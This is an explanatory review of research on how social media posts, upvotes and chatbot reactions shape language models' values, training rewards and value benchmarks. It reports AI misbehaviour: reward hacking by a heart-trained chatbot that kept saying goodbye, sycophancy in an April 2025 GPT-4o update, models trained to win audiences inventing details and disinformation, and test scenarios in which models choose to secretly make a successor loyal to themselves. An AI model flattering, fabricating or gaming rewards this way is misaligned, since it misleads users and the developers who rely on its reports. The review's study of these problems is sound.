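Another model also rated the answers to open-ended questions for alignment, roughly how well they fit human interests, on a scale up to 100. The original model scored 93.1. The Reddit copies scored 92.5 after light training, 75.0 after medium training and 86.9 after heavy training. The 75.0 figure has a margin of error of nearly 17 points, so the apparent dip and recovery may be noise, but the drop from 93.1 to 86.9 is better supported.

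Brach and colleagues don't describe their Reddit sample as selected by votes, so a model can lose truthfulness without any selection for popularity. They suggest that social media content in general has this effect, but other text may have it too, because they didn't train a copy of the model on ordinary web pages. In the brain rot experiment, training on web pages alone lowered Llama's score on science questions by 10.6 points. Much of the damage in both studies could come from training a finished chatbot on any raw text.

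### What survives post-training

Popular posts in the pretraining data matter less if post-training erases their effects. The best evidence on this comes from a study of texts about AI, not social media. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data differed only in what it contained about AI. Each model was pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, and for two of them, about 1% of those tokens came from added, computer-written texts.

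The researchers then gave the models situations such as designing a successor, and offered one responsible option and one "misaligned" one, such as secretly making the successor loyal to the model. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training. Only the first column of figures covers situations that the added texts were written to match.

| Texts about AI in pretraining | Matched situations | Other situations |
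|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added texts about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added texts about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the usual data still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added texts about good behaviour. Small amounts of pretraining text can therefore affect a model's behaviour even after ordinary post-training.

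It is less certain whether popular posts have such lasting effects. The added texts described how an AI behaves, and the researchers tested the model in the role of an AI. Popular posts mostly describe people, so a model might learn from them what people are like without behaving that way itself. Tice and colleagues also note that their post-training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, not with deception or the pursuit of power, so it may have left those tendencies unchanged. They trained only one model of each kind and tested it on choices between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in a real situation.

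The text a model is trained on can affect its behaviour in ways that only appear at a later stage of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got general web pages and another got texts in which someone criticises and corrects unsafe answers. The copies behaved almost identically after they were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Differences appeared in the next stage, when the researchers trained them to give answers that people or AI judges prefer. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the one trained on corrections of unsafe answers.

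The safety texts worked only when they came last. When another 500 million tokens of web pages followed them, the refusal rate fell by about 36 points on average, compared with about 21 when the same pages came first. The benefit also shrank as the model's earlier training grew, from 9.1 points when the added text equalled about 1% of that training to 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 at 0.0125%.

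By that standard, the junk in the brain rot experiment should have had almost no effect. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 12 million for every token of junk. The effects were large anyway, probably because the junk came after all of Meta's training and was followed by only a small amount of Alpaca data. The experiment therefore shows how easily a late update can disturb a finished chatbot, but it is weak evidence about the effect of popular posts scattered through a normal pretraining set.

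Lu and colleagues also looked for changes in values and found no stable ones. They ranked the copies by sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but the ranking changed when they scored the same test differently. They conclude that the last stage of pretraining affected refusals in particular, not the model's values in general.

### When post-training sets values

Post-training also introduces new values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked them by asking models 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic. Like the political slant of a video, these positions don't show which of Schwartz's values they reflect.

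Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made it 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral. Most of that shift came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely made it more neutral but raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

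Xing and colleagues also used Alpaca to restore their models' ability to follow instructions. Their control and junk models had the same Alpaca training, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. But it could move both models' positions in the same direction and hide some of what they had learned from the posts. An experiment on values should therefore test models before and after this step.

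The next stage is usually preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage changed models' positions much less than the previous one. They call the changes minimal, though one method raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points. They think this is because the better and worse answers in standard datasets usually take the same position, so the training does little to favour one position over another. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took different positions, the models' positions changed.

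If that explanation is right, standard preference data would do little to correct a model that overrates ambition and underrates caring, because few of the pairs contrast the two. Supervised fine-tuning could correct it if the examples included choices between them. But the study started from models that had finished pretraining, so it can't show how much pretraining contributed to their final positions.

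### When bad data helps

Removing angry or hostile posts from the training data isn't always best. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. As the 4chan share rose from zero to 25%, the models produced more toxic text but also got better at recognising toxicity.

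That recognition made the toxicity easier to remove. A model represents many concepts with a limited set of internal signals, so a concept that is rare in the training data tends to share signals with unrelated ones, and suppressing it damages them too. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct signal. When Li and colleagues suppressed the signal for toxicity during text generation, models trained on some 4chan posts became less toxic than models trained on none. Under strong suppression, the benefit reversed once the 4chan share grew too large, and they don't recommend a share of 25%.

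Tice and colleagues also found that their model trained with added texts about badly behaved AI was the most misaligned of their models before post-training, but less misaligned afterwards than the model trained on the usual data. But when they added such texts only near the end of pretraining, the harm could last through post-training. Bad examples may therefore be more useful early in training, when later training can build on them.

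A model might handle outrage better if it has read plenty of it in popular posts. This argument works less well for values such as achievement or pleasure. Developers agree that they want less toxicity, but nobody wants a model with no interest in achievement. The aim would be to correct the model's estimate of how much people care about achievement, and suppressing a signal is a crude way to do that.

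Another approach is to explain the bad data during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on replies from Change My View, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue with them. They trained a model on about 24,000 replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. In some versions, each training example included a request such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". They left this request out when testing the model.

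The idea is that the model learns to be hostile only when asked. Training with four of the five requests tried led to less harassment than the comparison method, which added an instruction to be respectful only at the test. The fifth request, for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" (an automatic filter for abusive content), didn't work. In general, the requests that made the untrained model most hostile also worked best in training.

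One of the comparison requests asked for a reply that would get a lot of Reddit karma. Wichers and colleagues treated it as unrelated to toxicity and report that the working requests did better than unrelated ones. Labelling posts as popular may therefore do little unless the model already connects popularity with the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. Developers would also have to identify that behaviour in advance, which is hard if the problem is a slight tilt in values that nobody has measured. Using the method on harmless Reddit replies also made the model somewhat worse at following instructions.

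### An experiment that would measure values

None of these experiments compares a model trained on engagement-selected posts with one trained on random posts and then measures basic values. Earlier work shows that it is feasible to measure what a model has learned about people from its sources. In 2023, Eric Chu and colleagues trained language models on the "media diets" of different audiences, such as particular news outlets, and used them to predict, with some success, how those audiences would answer survey questions. But audiences choose their media and may also be influenced by it, so good predictions don't show what would happen if an algorithm had chosen the content.

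A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect a random sample of all posts on one platform, including those with no engagement, and survey a random sample of its users with Schwartz's questionnaire.
2. Build one training set from random posts and another from the posts with the most engagement. Build a third from popular posts that match the random ones in length, topic and type of author, to see whether those features explain any difference.
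3. Train copies of the same partly trained model on equal amounts of each set, mixed with ordinary pretraining data. Keep one copy that gets no posts. Repeat each run several times, and vary the share of posts, since companies rarely disclose theirs.
4. Give every copy identical post-training and test it before and after.
5. Ask each copy to predict how the platform's users answered the questionnaire. Separately, ask it for advice in situations where values conflict, with several wordings of each question.

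The predictions would show the model's beliefs about people, and the advice would show its behavior. Suppose the survey finds that 28% of users have hedonism among their four most important values, while the copy that got no posts estimates 30%, the copy trained on random posts 35% and the copy trained on popular posts 45%. Training on random posts would then have added 5 percentage points to the model's estimate, and selecting posts by engagement would have added another 10. If the copy trained on popular posts had also estimated 35%, selection would have had no effect on this estimate, however much hedonism the feed contained.

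A small version would take little work because Xing and colleagues have already trained copies of Llama 3 8B on random posts and on popular posts of any length. Asking both copies the same questions about values would give a first estimate, but training a finished chatbot on posts alone could have a very different effect from mixing them into its pretraining data.

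## Upvotes, likes and reactions as a training reward

Popular posts can influence a model that never trains on their text, because developers can turn the votes on them into a reward. The model then learns to write the kind of reply that wins votes. Companies have done much the same with the heart and thumb reactions people give to chatbots.

### From two comments to a score

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from early 2023, is the usual reference for this method. It holds 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. In one example, someone asks how to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds. One reply suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and another says that raspberry stains fade within weeks.

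A reward model gives each reply a number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is noisy rationality applied to two options, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the enzyme reply 1.5 and the stain reply 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that voters preferred the enzyme reply. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning reply, which is 0.31 if the enzyme reply won and 1.31 if the stain reply did. If the stain reply won, training would raise its score and lower the enzyme reply's, and this adjustment would be much larger than the one made if the enzyme reply had won. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score replies that nobody has voted on.

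The chat model then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chat model close to its original behaviour.

The idea is older than the Stanford dataset. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 40.7 million pairs of Reddit comments ranked by votes, and other models on pairs ranked by the replies they drew. Votes and replies had a rank correlation of only 0.35, so a developer who rewards "engagement" still has to choose which kind. Questions tended to start longer conversations, for example, while a reply recommending a textbook got a high predicted vote.

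A single number also doesn't show why a reply won. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a teaching text on training from human feedback, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste among the qualities that a reward model combines into one score. Some of those qualities depend on the topic. A model trained on all the Stanford pairs picks the winner about 72% of the time, but according to the documentation, one trained on cooking votes will do poorly on votes about cars.

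### What else goes into a vote count

Comments posted early get more votes because more people see them. The Stanford dataset therefore keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, so the higher score can't be due to earlier posting. This also drops every pair in which the better answer came first. Gao and colleagues instead compared comments posted within an hour of each other. Both approaches compare replies to the same post, so a dull comment in a busy community can't beat a good one in a quiet community.

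Earlier votes are harder to deal with. A comment with many upvotes may attract more because people follow the crowd or because it is good. To separate these causes, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a news site an upvote or a downvote (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013). MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. One early upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Early downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

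In his own summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) adds that the extra upvotes came at least partly from people changing their opinions, not just from more positive people voting. The effect appeared for stories about politics, culture and business, but not for economics, IT or "fun". The site was similar to Reddit, and Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a later experiment with random votes on Reddit itself.

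If two equally good comments would each have earned 100 points, a lucky early vote for one could raise its score to 125. If that comment was posted later than the other, the Stanford rule would record a preference where there was none. The documentation acknowledges this herding and suggests considering training only on pairs with a large gap, such as one score being double the other. This should help, because a typical boost of 25% is too small to double a score, though some comments will have gained much more than the average.

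No rule for pairing comments removes the effect of community agreement, because the same voters judge both comments. The Stanford dataset includes over 41,000 pairs from Change My View, where voters may favour a comment because it is well argued or because they already agreed with its conclusion. Their agreement is useful evidence of that community's values. It becomes a problem when a developer treats it as evidence about people in general, because Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

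### KARMA

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used votes to teach models to "read the room", or suit their tone and humour to a conversation. They collected about 80,000 Reddit posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's score, rather than pairing comments. A one-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels predicted 70.8% of new ones correctly.

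The reward model's input didn't include a comment's posting time or community. But posting time still affected the labels, because an early comment is more likely to reach the 40% threshold. The Stanford rule would have reduced this problem.

Scott and Roberts then trained six language models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to raise the reward. The models practised on a curated set of chatbot conversations in the "Benign" variant and on Reddit conversations in the "Toxic" variant. The same reward model scored the models' replies in both variants, so even the Toxic variant didn't train models to copy Reddit comments. The researchers predicted that the Benign variant would have fewer harmful side effects.

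The table counts how many of the six models did better in each comparison. Ties don't count as better.

| Test | Benign better than original | Toxic better than original | Benign better than Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifying sentiment | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 3 | 1 |

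The prediction broadly held for toxicity and bias. Average toxicity fell from 0.073 to 0.050 in the Benign variant and to 0.061 in the Toxic one. But the two smallest Pythia models ended up less toxic after practising on Reddit than after practising on ordinary chats, and the Benign variant didn't reduce racial bias, which Scott and Roberts trace to the reward model. The bias scores are also hard to interpret. Five of the six models leaned towards the anti-stereotypical sentences before training, so pushing them further that way isn't clearly an improvement.

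The prediction failed for truthfulness. All six models became less truthful in the Benign variant, and five did worse there than in the Toxic one. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy, since the Benign models were never exposed to Reddit. This is plausible, because people can vote without checking facts. But the paper's abstract is wrong that factuality fell in all conditions, since the three Pythia models scored as more truthful in the Toxic variant. Scott and Roberts also didn't compare this reward with one unrelated to votes, so some of the loss may come from this kind of training in general.

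The evidence for better conversation is weak. The tests measured how well models recognise jokes and classify sentiment, not how well they hold a conversation. Average humour scores rose from 0.501 to 0.511 in the Benign variant and 0.516 in the Toxic one. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the items are jokes.

In a further test, the reward model was also given the community and the time of posting, and it predicted votes better. But Falcon 1B, one of the two models trained with it, became more toxic (from 0.058 to 0.100) and worse at recognising humour. Results for the other, Pythia 1B, were mixed. Knowing that a comment was posted at a busy hour helps predict its score but doesn't help a model write a good reply, so accuracy at predicting votes is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be.

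### Hearts and thumbs for chatbots

People also react to chatbots directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users give to about one reply in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week.

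The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

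People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted.

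The other main change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Rewarding hearts seems to have favoured warmth over excitement or ambition, unlike the common guess about feeds, although Han and colleagues didn't measure basic values. The reward also conflicted with safety, because users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones.

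Later work at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found user reactions too noisy to be the main reward, even after heavy filtering, so they relied mostly on trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. They used reactions mainly to help select training examples.

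Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. The exception, version 12, raised its predicted score too far. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emoji. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

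Some behavior improved during training for engagement. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But annotators had also marked and rewritten such replies, so engagement alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

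One of the changes was an extra reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

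The user tests before release had the same weakness as the reward, because both measured immediate reactions. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may enjoy being told that the plan is brilliant and regret leaving only months later, so neither a thumbs rating nor a short trial would record the harm. Clicks are hard to interpret for the same reason, since people's immediate preferences can conflict with their considered ones.

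OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Combining everyone's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into one reward has the same limitation, because people want different things.

### Competing for an audience

In these examples, approval was one reward among several. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when winning an audience is the only goal. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of twenty invented people chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In the runs shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's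 comments.

The audiences were themselves played by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each message misrepresented the product or spread disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Untruthful messages before | Untruthful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
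| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Untruthful messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78. The much-quoted 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama became more truthful on the same task while still winning more often, so competing for attention doesn't always reward falsehood. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains from one training run with harms from another, so the table is a better guide.

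The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by life story, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average. They also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the model had become more persuasive to people, but not that people would keep rewarding invented details. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, while a real customer who expects silicone and receives plastic can return the case and leave a bad review.

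### Approval and frequency

Training on text teaches a model what is common, whereas a reward pushes it towards what wins approval. If 10% of the replies in a collection of text are flattering, a model that learns to imitate them all will flatter about 10% of the time. If a developer first filters the replies by votes, and flattering ones are twice as likely to pass, the figure rises to about 18%.

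With a reward, the increase depends on how hard the developer pushes. If β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, the best the chat model can do is

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

If flattery scores one point higher than plain speech and β is 0.5, as in KARMA, flattery rises from 10% to 45% of replies. If β is 0.2, it rises to 94%. A slight preference in what people upvote can therefore become the model's usual behaviour, even though most of the replies people wrote were plain. Saying goodbye, which appears in fewer than 1% of replies, could spread in the same way under a reward for hearts.

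A reward is a poorer way to teach a model about people, because it can make a reply more common only if the model already sometimes writes it. None of these experiments tested whether a reward from votes or reactions changes what a model believes people value, so the evidence concerns manners and truthfulness much more than basic values.

A mistake in the reward can also be easier to undo than one in the pretraining text. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day because it had added the new reward late in training and still had the older version. A developer who finds a similar tilt in the pretraining text may have no earlier version of the model without it, and would then have to train it out or start again.

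## Social media judgements as a test of models' values

Developers who never train on posts or votes may still use them to decide whether a model has good values. Some tests use social media users' judgements as the correct answers, while others only use posts as questions. Either way, the posts have already been selected by engagement.

### A wrong answer key

Suppose a survey finds that the public ranks five values in one order, and a count of viral posts gives a different order. Model A has learned the public's order, and model B the order in viral posts.

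| Value | Public and model A | Viral posts and model B |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 |
| Universal concern | 2 | 5 |
| Security | 3 | 4 |
| Achievement | 4 | 2 |
| Hedonism | 5 | 1 |

If the score is the rank correlation with viral posts, model B gets a perfect 1 and model A gets −0.7. A developer who trusted this test would choose B, or retrain A in a way that made it less accurate about people. Adding more viral posts would make the scores more precise but no more correct. The test would be fine for choosing a model to predict which posts go viral.

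### Short videos as test questions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Spectrum*, used over 50,000 short videos from TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels to test vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. They wanted to know which of Schwartz's ten original values the models prefer. The test has three steps:

1. An AI agent scrolled through the platforms and took a screenshot two seconds into each video.
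2. The researchers chose ten keywords for each value, such as "equality" for universalism. An image-matching model called CLIP found screenshots that fitted them, and each model saw five per keyword.
3. Eight models answered yes or no to "Do you like the content of this image?" A model's score for a value is its percentage of yes answers.

The table gives the average score over all eight models, then the scores of two of them. The paper's appendix also reports scores for a second sample of 50 pictures per value.

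| Value | Eight models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, second sample | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 73 | 90 | 94 | 70 | 66 |
| Benevolence | 73 | 88 | 94 | 68 | 80 |
| Tradition | 73 | 68 | 92 | 66 | 64 |
| Self-direction | 71 | 78 | 98 | 70 | 72 |
| Conformity | 69 | 86 | 96 | 58 | 72 |
| Hedonism | 67 | 76 | 98 | 66 | 82 |
| Achievement | 65 | 86 | 94 | 60 | 80 |
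| Power | 64 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Security | 61 | 78 | 90 | 58 | 76 |
| Stimulation | 55 | 56 | 98 | 34 | 72 |

In the main test, pictures of universalism and benevolence scored highest and pictures of stimulation scored lowest. Tradition came close behind the top two, although it ranks ninth out of ten in international surveys. But the second sample makes it hard to treat these scores as a measure of a model's values. Claude's score for power was 50 in the main test, its second-lowest, and 90 in the second sample, its highest. With 50 pictures, a score of 70 has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain a change of 40 points. The scores must depend heavily on the particular pictures or on some detail of the procedure.

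Li and colleagues only partly checked the balance of values in their videos. Achievement, hedonism and power appeared most often, and tradition was rare. They showed every model the same number of pictures for each value, so this imbalance doesn't directly affect the scores. But they didn't compare the collection with a random sample of all videos or with a survey of people's values. They also didn't ask people whether they liked the pictures, so there is no human score to compare with a model's. A model might reject a picture of a motorbike stunt because it looks dangerous, but many people who love excitement might reject it too.

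Three annotators checked the labels on 500 screenshots, and 90.6% of their answers confirmed that the picture reflected the intended value. But they were asked only about that value, so a picture of a family on holiday could pass as either benevolence or hedonism. Most of the pictures also have Western cultural features (78.6% of a sample of 2,614).

In another part of the benchmark, the platform's ranking affects the score. The model plays an invented person, spending 45 seconds on each video that suits this person and skipping the rest. It scores well if the platform then recommends a larger share of suitable videos. When GPT-4o was given simple instructions, this share rose from 7.6% to 11.8% on TikTok but fell from 22.4% to 20.2% on Instagram. A low score could mean that the model plays the role badly or that the platform adapts slowly.

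### Verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters tag their replies with a judgement, such as "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole". After 18 hours, a bot takes the tag in the highest-scored comment as the verdict (*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022). So if one witty comment blaming the poster gets 400 votes, and sixty comments that don't blame the poster get five votes each, the verdict still goes against the poster.

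Researchers use these verdicts to measure flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave eleven models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average, compared with 0% for humans. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. The test therefore counts any disagreement with the forum as flattery, so a thoughtful person who disagreed with a tenth of the verdicts would score 10%. The study also found evidence of flattery outside Reddit, where the models endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

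*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that flatter the user from models that disagree with Reddit. It uses 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault, each rewritten by GPT-4o from the other person's side. A model that disagrees with Reddit should blame the original poster and clear the other person, while a model that flatters clears whoever is telling the story.

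| Model | Conflicts in which it cleared both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |
| Average of eleven models | 48% |

A model may clear both sides without meaning to flatter either. The models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, without the forum's option to say that neither person was, so a model that thought neither had done much wrong would have to clear both. Some models also don't judge the story at all. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that models with no training beyond pretraining give almost the same label to every post. A model would score 100% for flattery if it always cleared the narrator and 0% if it always blamed the narrator.

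The rewritten stories are another weakness. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week project, found that 52% of them had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out that the narrator lied, a model may be right to clear the narrator. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of flattery by 13 percentage points.

Researchers can avoid relying on the forum's verdict by comparing a model's own answers with each other. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge each poster's actions independently and then reply to the poster. Models that had judged the actions to be wrong often didn't say so in the reply. This is good evidence of flattery even if Reddit's verdicts are poor, but a model with terrible judgement would pass the test if it stated its views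 consistently.

The way someone tells a story also changes the models' verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts while keeping the conflict the same. Four models changed their verdicts 24.3% of the time when the rewrite changed the point of view, and 7.5% of the time after trivial edits. Simply repeating the test gave inconsistent verdicts for 4% to 13% of posts. Small differences between models in how often they agree with the forum therefore mean little.

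### Who judges, and which stories reach the top

Votes on Reddit are anonymous, but some evidence exists about who comments. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, identified 105,376 users of the forum who had mentioned their age and gender in posts. About 69% were women, and the median birth year was 1998. Women wrote 81% of the 126,716 comments they analysed. These users are only 4% of everyone in the data, so the rest may differ. An older survey of subscribers, reported by Vice, found a young and mostly Western group. Over 68% lived in North America, 77% were aged 18 to 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or older.

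The gender imbalance probably has a small effect on verdicts. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. Women wrote about 82% of the comments on women's posts and 80% of those on men's, so female posters would have an advantage of about two points. Age and country could matter more in some disputes, such as those over what adult children owe their parents, but the study doesn't compare countries.

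Commenters can also influence one another. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the forum, then showed some of them how its users had split. Seeing the split raised the share of judgements that people reversed or became less sure of from 5.3% to 15.9%, and made other people more confident. The forum's users see comments and scores instead of a chart, but when a verdict has thousands of votes, those votes are clearly not independent opinions.

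The posts aren't a random sample of moral life either. Nautilus describes an analysis of 369,161 of them, in which 21% were about family, 8.4% about work and 4.2% about weddings. In real life, people can't face nearly half as many dilemmas about weddings as about work. Votes skew the selection further. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that posts typically score higher when the forum clears the author than when it blames them.

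A test built from top posts would therefore contain many blameless narrators, so a lenient model would appear to have good judgement. A model that cleared every poster would agree with 70% of the comments that Hou and colleagues analysed, but it would get the worst possible score on the 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster.

### Models that label, judge and take the test

Researchers often use language models to label the values in posts, and those models have probably learned partly from social media. Suppose readers would find hedonism in 20% of a set of posts. A model that has learned to associate cheerfulness with pleasure labels all of those posts as hedonistic and a quarter of the others too, for a total of 40%. If researchers then use 40% as the correct answer when testing other models, a model that correctly estimates 20% will look badly wrong, while one that makes the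 same error as the labeling model will look accurate.

Agreement between models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini both ranking hedonism and stimulation first, is weak confirmation that they are right. Two models may have learned the same mistake from the same posts, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

The tests of flattery have a similar problem. In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o rewrote the stories, judged the written replies and was one of the eleven models tested. Cheng and colleagues reduced the risk by comparing its judgements with those of three people on 450 examples. GPT-4o matched the majority at least 83% of the time on each measure. They also got similar results with other models as judges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini to rewrite their stories and left it out of the models they tested, a simple precaution other researchers could copy.

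Researchers can use human annotation to correct a model's systematic labelling errors. If people check a random sample of posts, researchers can estimate how often the model labels a post as expressing hedonism when readers don't, then adjust the total or retrain the model. After Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human labels, its scores for new posts differed from the human consensus by 0.76 points on average, compared with 1.11 for a single person's scores.

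But annotators can judge only the posts they receive. In that study, GPT-4o removed 37% of the public posts as too hard to understand before people labelled the rest. Some were probably spam, but others may have been jokes between friends, which could express affection that only those friends would recognise. More annotators wouldn't restore those posts, add any from people who never post, or remove the disagreement between readers whose values differ.

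### Tests that avoid feeds

Researchers can also give a model a values questionnaire directly, without using posts. This is easy to do, and the same questions have been tried on people in many countries. But Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, found response biases in such tests, and they cite evidence that models' answers to closed questions differ from what they write freely. Question format matters too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the position of the instructions and the order of the verdict and explanation, the verdicts agreed just 67.6% of the time. A model may also have been trained on the questionnaire and learned which answers sound admirable.

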